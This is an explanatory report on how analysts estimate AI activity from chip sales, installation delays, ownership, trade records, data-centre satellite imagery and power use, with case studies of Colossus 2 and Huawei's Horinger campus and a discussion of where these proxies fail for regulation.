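# Chip sales, data centres and energy use as measures of AI activity, and what oversight can use instead

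## Why regulators and forecasters count chips

The artificial intelligence (AI) behind today's chatbots and coding assistants runs on specialised processors, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Outsiders cannot see how much AI these companies are building or using, but they can see the hardware fairly well. Governments and forecasters therefore use hardware as a proxy for AI activity, which they estimate from chip sales, data centre construction and electricity use. This method works as long as a given amount of hardware yields a stable, or at least known, amount of AI, but better software, chip designs and training methods keep changing that amount.

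### Training, inference and the units of compute

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the model processes large quantities of data while an algorithm sets or changes the weights to reduce the model's errors. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. Training and inference both use compute, which means computing power and also the hardware that supplies it.

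Engineers measure the size of a computing job in FLOP (floating-point operations) and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives two rules of thumb for language models. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data, because after the model processes a token, the algorithm must trace the error back through the model, which takes roughly twice as much compute as the first pass. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. Thirty billion such answers use as much compute as the training did, and a service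 that gives a billion answers a day reaches that total in a month.

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count means little, so analysts convert them to a common unit. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the conversion that the research group Epoch AI uses. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre processor that Nvidia released in 2022. The conversion compares chips only by their peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers (numbers stored in eight binary digits). An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and Amazon's Trainium2 counts as two-thirds of an H100. In January 2026 the world total was above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

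Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of their peak speed for 8-bit numbers, 100,000 H100s would need 72 days to do this. With 16-bit numbers, which the chips process about half as fast, they would need 145 days. An H100-equivalent therefore measures maximum speed under one set of conditions, and the same number of them can do quite different amounts of work.

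### Why compute attracts regulators

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for governing AI through its hardware. The three technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains data, an algorithm or a finished model can easily copy it. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them a good point of control.

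Compute is detectable because the largest systems contain tens of thousands of chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its building needs permits and can cover several football fields. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Algorithms are harder to restrict, as the US government found when it tried and failed to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Its supply chain is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) traces nearly all AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on the Dutch company ASML for its most complex machines and mostly on three firms for memory. Huawei's chips, roughly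 6% of the total in 2025, come through a separate supply chain, so this concentration gives less control over China than over most other countries.

These properties describe the hardware far more than the work it does. Concentration of supply concerns the factories that make chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a data centre does not identify the models on it, and that most large data centres hold general-purpose computers. Exclusion does affect use, but mainly by granting or refusing access to a particular customer. Quantification has two meanings, which Sastry and colleagues separate in a footnote: measuring the capacity of a set of chips, which anyone with the specifications can work out, and measuring the compute that went into a particular model. The second does concern use, but in 2024 the methods for measuring it were not yet fully standard. Sastry and colleagues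 rate compute high on all four properties, but rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability.

Regulators worry mostly about AI models, so the case for counting chips needs a link between chips and models. Sastry and colleagues base this link on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models perform better, fairly predictably, as developers train them with more compute. Even so, they call training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

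Governments and analysts use hardware counts in four ways. Laws set requirements for models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set this threshold at 10^26. Export controls bar the sale of the fastest chips to rival countries to limit the AI those countries can train and run. Treaty verification would use chips and data centres to check that states keep to agreed limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the common argument for this approach, which is that compute is observable and countable in ways that model capabilities and training data are not. Forecasters extrapolate from chip sales to estimate how much AI the industry will be able to train and run in the coming years.

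### From a chip sale to AI output

Several steps lie between a sale and a working model, and each of them can enter the estimate as a factor:

**AI output = chips sold × share installed × share used for the activity in question × utilisation × output per fully used chip**

Chips sold are best expressed in H100-equivalents. The share installed is below 100% because, as You and colleagues note, chips are installed some time after they are bought. The next factor depends heavily on whose chips they are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's stock is not held by the leading AI developers. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 served neither inference nor training runs, which leaves research experiments as the likely main use.

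Utilisation is the share of a chip's possible work that it actually does. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) gives a typical range of 35–50% for well-optimised work and as little as 10–20% for other work.

The last factor depends on which output the analyst is measuring. The specification sheet gives the figure for FLOP, but the number of tokens depends as much on the model and the software as on the chip. By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter, a model half the size yields about twice the tokens. According to The Decoder, Nvidia reports that software changes raised the throughput of one of its systems 2.7 times in six months, on the same hardware and model. Some of that gain may come from higher utilisation and some from more output per fully used chip. An outsider would struggle to separate the two, and neither would appear in sales figures.

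Small uncertainties in each factor multiply into a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has bought a million H100-equivalents, has installed 90% of them, devotes 30% of those to training and runs them at 40% utilisation. That is equivalent to 108,000 chips training at full speed. In a year they would perform nearly 7 × 10^27 operations, enough for about 14 training runs of Grok 4's size. An analyst might know the sales figure exactly but be able to place installation only between 80% and 95%, the training share between 20% and 40%, and utilisation between 30% and 50%. The analyst's estimate could then be anywhere from 48,000 to 190,000 chips, a fourfold range.

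The calculation for training needs one more term, the compute required to reach a given level of capability. Dividing total training FLOP by that amount gives the number of models at that level that the hardware could produce. The compute required falls as researchers find better methods, a trend called algorithmic progress. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that it falls by a factor of two to six every year.

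### When the proxy fails

Decoupling is a change over time in the ratio between hardware and the AI activity it supports. It occurs when any factor that comes after chips sold in the chain changes, or when the compute that a given capability requires changes. Li measured a case of it in November 2026, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Compute capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times. Li's measure of agent capacity includes memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP per second. On average, each H100-equivalent could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

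A proxy is still usable if its ratio to what it measures changes by a known amount. An analyst who knows about the factor of 1.8 can multiply by it. A regulator who knew that the compute needed for a certain capability halved every year could halve the legal threshold every year. The problem arises when nobody knows the size of the change. If algorithmic progress runs at a factor of two a year, a given capability takes an eighth of the original compute after three years. At a factor of six, it takes less than a two-hundredth, and that range is too wide for anyone to set a sensible threshold.

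Chip counts also fail as a proxy when the amount of work done per chip differs between actors. If two companies have the same number of chips, but one runs them at 45% utilisation and the other at 15%, the first gets three times as much work from them, and a correction based on the industry average will be wrong for both. A forecaster estimating the world total can tolerate these errors, provided the average is about right, but they are a problem for treaty inspectors and export-control officials, who have to judge individual countries or companies.

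Shafiq and Biewer argue that this problem is growing. When nearly all AI ran on similar, steadily improving chips, peak FLOP per second tracked real performance reasonably well, but newer designs do not fit the usual measures. Groq's processor, for example, builds its memory into the chip. It therefore scores zero on a standard yardstick, the speed of the link to separate high-bandwidth memory, but moves data at 150 terabytes per second, many times faster than Nvidia's B200. An AI system built on unusual chips could match or surpass its rivals and still stay below limits that officials wrote with Nvidia's products in mind. Shafiq and Biewer do not think this is imminent, and expect familiar designs to remain dominant until about 2028. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to using these measures in lasting laws and treaties than in next year's forecast.

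How useful a chip count is also depends on what it is meant to measure. People use chip counts to estimate how much AI companies train their models, how much they run them, and how capable the models are, often without saying which.

The weak point in estimating the amount of training from chip counts is the share of chips used for it. Sastry and colleagues cite older industry estimates that inference takes 80–90% of AI computing. That range is fairly precise for inference, but it leaves 10–20% for training, so the estimate of training is uncertain by a factor of two even without other sources of error.

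Most AI compute goes to running models, but chip counts are still a weak basis for estimating how much AI is in use, because the number of tokens per chip depends on software and model size, which can change within months. National counts also miss small users, since a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips.

Capability is the furthest removed from the hardware, because estimating it requires every factor in the chain, plus algorithmic progress and how a developer concentrates its chips. If the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 could have worked as one machine at 40% utilisation, they would have finished the arithmetic for Grok 4 in about 12 hours. The size of the world's stock is therefore a poor guide to the largest model in it, which depends on how many chips one developer commits to one run, and for how long. Capability can also spread without any new chip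 sales to count, because others can run a model on machines they already own if its developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them.

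## From chips sold to chips in use

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so even sales figures are estimates. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, which keeps separate datasets on the chips that companies sell, the countries that receive them, the firms that own them and the developers that use them.

### Estimating sales from revenue

Nvidia sells the most AI chips and also discloses the most about them. Every quarter it reports the revenue of its data-centre division, divided into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly AI chips and the servers that hold them. Epoch AI takes the compute revenue, attributes 95–99% of it to hardware, and splits this among chip models according to what Nvidia's managers tell investors about each product. Dividing by an average price then gives a number of chips:

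**chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × share of that chip model ÷ average price**

An estimate of computing power based on chip revenue can be badly wrong if it gets the product mix wrong, even when the revenue figure is exact. One example is the H20, a much weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. About 13% of that, or $13 billion, came from the H20. At roughly $12,200 each, that is about 1.1 million chips, close to the one million that analysts estimated for 2024. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents, so together they add about 160,000 H100-equivalents to the world total. Had customers spent the same money on H100s, at about $28,000 each, they would have received some 460,000 chips and nearly three times the computing power.

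Prices are another weak point, because large buyers negotiate discounts and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers, which cost more per chip. Epoch AI assumes an average 2024 price of $25,000 to $32,000 for the H100 and its successor, the H200.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales figures that allow a rare check on outside estimates. He said the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package as separate chips, so the comparable Blackwell figure is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period, which are 8% too high and 15% too low. When Epoch AI corrected an error in its code in January 2026, the Hopper estimate rose above Huang's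 figure, and the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly to bring it back down. This makes the Hopper estimate less independent of Huang's figure, so Blackwell is probably the fairer test of the method.

Nvidia's financial quarters end in January, April, July and October, while Epoch AI reports by calendar quarter. Epoch AI assumes that sales run at a constant rate within each financial quarter, so it counts two-thirds of the sales from November to January in the last quarter of the year and one-third in the first quarter of the next year. In a growing market, this counts some chips too early, but it does not change the long-run total.

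Other companies disclose less, and each needs its own method. Google designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google, then estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. AMD reports AI chips and ordinary server processors in the same division, so Epoch AI must first separate them. For Amazon, Epoch AI relies mainly on the company's statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in early 2026.

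Huawei publishes no figures that would support a revenue-based estimate, so Epoch AI combines outside estimates, which vary widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips, of which 653,000 were the stronger 910C. Analysts at Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910C and the older 910B. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The Commerce Department's figure is well below that interval, since 200,000 Ascends would amount to about 150,000 H100-equivalents even if all of them were 910Cs.

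Sales by the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon are easier to estimate, because its annual report gives unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for use outside data centres, and the remaining 110,000 amount to less than 30,000 H100-equivalents.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span about a factor of two, but some are much wider or narrower. For H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates 681,000 chips, with an interval of 580,000 to 797,000. For one TPU version in the previous quarter, it estimates 40,000, with an interval of 16,000 to 72,000. Some later corrections have also been large. In January 2026 the researchers were "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2s, and their central estimate was 2.5 million. They cut that estimate to 1.4 million after Amazon's statement in February. When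 Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates in January, its figure for Google's computing power rose by 36% but the number of chips rose by only 5%, because the researchers now thought Google had switched to newer TPUs sooner.

Such errors matter less for the world total. The Trainium2 correction removed about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of the total sold by the end of 2025. The total also leaves out some chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, Intel's Gaudi and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it describes its research on most of them as fairly shallow.

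### How fast the total is growing

Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (Epoch AI, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report slower growth in the capacity that companies add each quarter, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold increase in 2023.

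The two rates differ mainly because the 3.3 includes the surge in sales during 2023 and the 2.5 leaves that year out. Quarterly sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later, as Nvidia began to sell the H100 in volume. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI obtained the 3.3 by fitting a trend, starting in 2022, to the computing power sold in each quarter.

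When sales growth slows, growth in the stock of chips also takes time to slow. The world's stock still tripled in 2025 because it had been so small before the surge that one year's sales exceeded all earlier sales combined. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth rate will gradually fall towards 2.5. A three-year extrapolation gives a 36-fold increase at 3.3 times a year, but a 16-fold increase at 2.5.

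Additions may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

Many commentators follow only Nvidia's sales, since they are the easiest to find. Nvidia's chips make up a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and its accounts don't cover other chips, such as TPUs, whose shipments can rise or fall quite differently. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that TPU shipments rose by 65%, to about 800,000 chips, between Broadcom's second and third financial quarters of 2026. Because the newer models are more powerful, the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

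Adding Broadcom's revenue to Nvidia's would not solve the problem, because the two companies charge different prices for similar computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for its seventh-generation TPU, which counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.5 and costs $33,000 to $42,000. A dollar spent on TPUs therefore buys nearly three times as much rated computing power, so total spending on chips will understate growth whenever buyers move from Nvidia's chips to Google's. More buyers may do so now that Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has also started to ship the first chip designed for OpenAI.

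### Installation, idle chips and retirement

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. (The January 2026 figure of 15 million included Nvidia revenue only up to October.) Not all of the 20 million were running, because a chip's first buyer may be a manufacturer that builds it into a server, and the server then has to reach a data centre, where technicians install and test it.

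Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how many chips are in operation from earlier sales. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it takes two quarters, only the chips sold by the end of June were running, or about 12 million. The extra quarter lowers the estimate by 4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI was using at the time.

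Delay matters this much because sales are growing so fast. When the stock of chips triples every year, 24% of it is less than three months old and 42% is less than six months old. If it doubled every year, those shares would be 16% and 29%. The same installation delay will cause a smaller error once growth slows.

There is little evidence on how long the delay actually is. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed an installation time of about three months in 2025, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. That time is counted from when CoreWeave receives the hardware, but Nvidia may book the sale earlier, when it delivers to a server manufacturer. Delays can also affect the whole industry at once. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 systems for months after cloud companies had received them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a range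 of half a quarter to two quarters for the delay.

The documentation also notes that a typical delay can mislead when delays vary. If buyers stored two-thirds of their chips for a year and installed the rest immediately, the typical delay would be one year. Applying that delay to a stock that triples annually would suggest that only 33% of it was running. The true share would be 56%, because a third of the past year's chips, which make up most of the stock, would already be in use.

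Some chips that are ready to run still stand idle. Epoch AI does not model this, and counts a chip as used if a developer has it available. Indirect evidence makes it unlikely that millions of chips lie unused for long. The think tank CNAS (2026) says chip production is limiting the growth of AI computing in 2026, with demand outpacing many manufacturers' forecasts. Epoch AI reports that hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Amazon described its Trainium2 chips as fully subscribed. Buyers might hoard chips for a while to secure supply, but few would keep paying for hardware they could not install. This evidence is little help in estimating shorter gaps, such as the hours when a company has rented chips but has no job ready for them.

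Retired chips are a smaller problem for now. Epoch AI expects a chip to last three to six years and does not subtract any that have failed or been scrapped. Its quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even if owners had scrapped all of those chips by the end of 2025, the cumulative total would be only about 9% too high. The error will grow as owners retire their much larger purchases from 2024 and 2025.

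### Which countries have the chips

Export controls depend on where chips end up, which sales figures do not show. Epoch AI estimates this from customs records and data on chips that countries make for themselves. The method works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of them are shipped from there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. The Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere, and a count of chips would make China's position look much stronger than it is.

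Customs records were not designed for this purpose, and AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) shows how inaccurate they can be for chips of all kinds. Based on its consumption, the United States should import about 15% of the world's chip production, but its official chip imports in 2023 were only 3% of the world total. A chip that arrives inside a finished product is usually recorded as that product. Most AI chips travel inside servers, so analysts also have to track trade in servers and estimate which ones contain AI chips.

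Smuggling adds a further error, and mismatched trade records are one of the few ways to detect it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that Chinese records show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025. Malaysia's records show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, a typical price for AI servers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap of about $3 billion as a sign of smuggling. The gap is consistent with cases that US prosecutors have brought, but Stewart acknowledges that it does not prove anyone diverted these servers. At $35,000 per chip, a common price for H100s sold in servers, the gap would equal roughly 90,000 H100s.

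Juniewicz's much larger estimate, for all routes, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the country's AI computing power, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million and agrees with a 10% share of the 20 million sold worldwide. The total is still very uncertain. If legally acquired and home-made chips come to about 1.3 million, the interval for smuggling alone would allow any total from 1.6 to 2.9 million.

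Epoch AI notes that the estimate is somewhat higher than those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, though each median falls within the others' intervals. Investigators who count only documented cases will find fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, searched six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

The smuggling estimate covers only hardware that entered China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. US rules generally permit this but restrict certain uses and customers. A chip in a Malaysian data centre counts towards Malaysia's imports even if a company in Beijing uses all of its computing time.

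### Owners and users

In the United States, too, the companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most developers of the leading AI models do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, but they have to share them with the rest of the business.

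Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025 of the computing power that five leading developers used for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
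| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals rest on different kinds of evidence. SpaceXAI's is narrow because nearly all its chips were in two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and its parent company, SpaceX, has published details about them. OpenAI's comes from its own disclosures of electrical capacity, and a separate calculation from its reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mostly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's electrical capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity, but Anthropic's reported spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests that the memo, if anything, overstated it. However, growth late in the year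 and cheaper chips could explain the difference between the two ratios.

Most of the uncertainty about Google DeepMind's computing comes from how Google divides up chips that analysts have already counted. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI assumes that 69%, or 3.4 million, were running. According to Google's chief financial officer, about half of its AI computing went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which comes to 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The true overall share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, and better sales data would not narrow that range.

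The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million in operation if installation takes one quarter. If it takes two quarters, only 12 million were running. The longer delay also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta, which reduces the five developers' total to about 5.6 million and makes their share 47%. Without that adjustment, the share would be 51%. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's running AI chips, but this is far from certain.

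Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown of the rest, though some large uses are known. Recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see, are probably among the largest. Industry analysts estimated in mid-2025 that these systems used 50–60% of Meta's AI chips. Google runs similar systems for its advertising business, and its cloud division serves thousands of outside companies. Other chips are used to run open-weight models, generate images and video, or do research in biology and robotics. Smaller language model developers also use some of the chips, as do Chinese companies, whose roughly 2 million H100-equivalents all fall outside the five. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, but outsiders know little about how many chips these projects use.

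Which chips count towards each developer's share is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. It includes the chips cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models, about 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. Counting both sets of chips, or neither, would widen OpenAI's lead.

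Rentals between rivals can change these figures within weeks. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's two data centres in Memphis, and part of the other, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic had used in December. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from October to Google, which itself rents computing power to Anthropic. These deals would not appear in sales, import or ownership data, but they changed the computing power available to two competing developers by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents.

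The number of chips a developer uses does not show what it uses them for. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after devoting a larger share to research and development in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025. Both companies devoted a smaller share to inference than the 80–90% of AI computing given in older industry estimates. Those estimates would imply that OpenAI used 170,000 to 350,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025, whereas its reported spending implies about 900,000.

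## Data centres and electricity as measures

Sales records and company accounts give totals for a country or a firm, but they do not show how much compute is at a single site. To estimate that, analysts use satellite images of data centres and the permits that owners usually have to file before building. They use this evidence to estimate how much electrical power a site can use, and then how many chips it holds.

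### From rooftops to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group compiles a public list of AI data centres. The researchers find candidates in news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other organisations' databases, then look for each site in satellite images. From above, an AI data centre can look like a warehouse except for the equipment outside: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation that connects it to the grid.

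The cooling units matter most for the estimate, because almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Sharp images (30 centimetres per pixel or better) show the type of unit, how many there are and how many fans each one has. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so it can estimate a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

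**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

IT power is the most power that the servers and network equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

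One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW under standard industry conversions.

Most estimates are less accurate than this. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had other evidence, such as a known number of chips, the model's results were 77% to 118% of the reference value. The researchers had tuned the model partly on the same data, so this test overstates its accuracy. They also estimate that a figure for IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

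Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although a single centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

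Permits fill some of these gaps. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which gives the number and size of its generators. Owners often install enough generators to back up the full load, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Epoch AI had six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

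Other researchers would find it hard to repeat this work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its model to companies.

### From megawatts to chips

Images do not show which chips are inside a building. If the owner has not disclosed them, Epoch AI assumes that the site holds whatever the owner was buying about three months before it opened. It then calculates:

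**number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)**

The two overheads account for the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment that surround each AI chip. For most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined multiplier of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power. The site's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their rated speed.

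This step makes the site estimates depend on estimates of who owns which chips. Some of those ownership estimates are themselves based on data centres. Epoch AI, for example, bases its figure for xAI's chips on its analysis of xAI's sites, so the researchers have to exclude such figures to avoid circular reasoning.

Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. It estimates that the list covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If the missing sites had similar chips, the world's AI data centres would have about 34 GW of IT power, or 20 to 52 GW across that interval. In September, the list had 86 sites and covered 44%. The added sites raised coverage by only two percentage points because the world's stock of chips was growing too.

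Some kinds of data centre are more likely than others to be in the missing half. Sites below 100 MW are hard to find, the list mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and coverage is less complete outside the United States. Site lists are therefore much better for identifying the largest data centres than for estimating a world total.

### Colossus 2 and Horinger

The largest data centre on the list is Colossus 2, one of SpaceX's two sites in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) traces its growth through dated images. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. By September the site had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. SpaceX later disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that its first group of chips there had about 110,000 GB200 processors using about 210 MW, which fits the images from that autumn.

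Having both the power and the processor count also clears up an ambiguity. A GB200 is strictly a module with two AI chips, but people in the industry often use the name for a single chip. SpaceX's figures work out at about 1,900 watts per processor, close to the 1,833 watts that a GB200 server needs for each chip, so SpaceX must have been counting single chips. If it had been counting modules, the compute would have been twice as large.

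By June 2026, Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 chips, 946 MW of IT power and 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone probably hold equipment other than AI servers, which floor space alone would not show. They have few cooling towers, whereas AI servers need a lot of cooling because they tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. Four buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

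By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be running. Satellite images showed water vapour above a cooling tower at one building and coloured smears on cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning. Such images cannot show how many of the racks inside are full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that 76% were, the reported rate for the surrounding district, and so counts only 170 MW for the three buildings.

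Cottier and Bye infer the number of chips from Huawei's estimated sales, allowing four months for installation. They get about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger's size relative to Colossus 2 depends on the measure. In mid-2026 it had about 26% as many chips, 18% as much power and 7% as much compute. Each of its Huawei chips accounted for about 70% as much power as an Nvidia chip at Colossus 2 but supplied only 28% as much compute. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which reduces Horinger's share of compute to 5.5%. Even the top of the interval for Horinger's compute is less than a tenth of the new Colossus 2 figure, so Colossus 2 is clearly far larger, although Horinger's exact size is uncertain.

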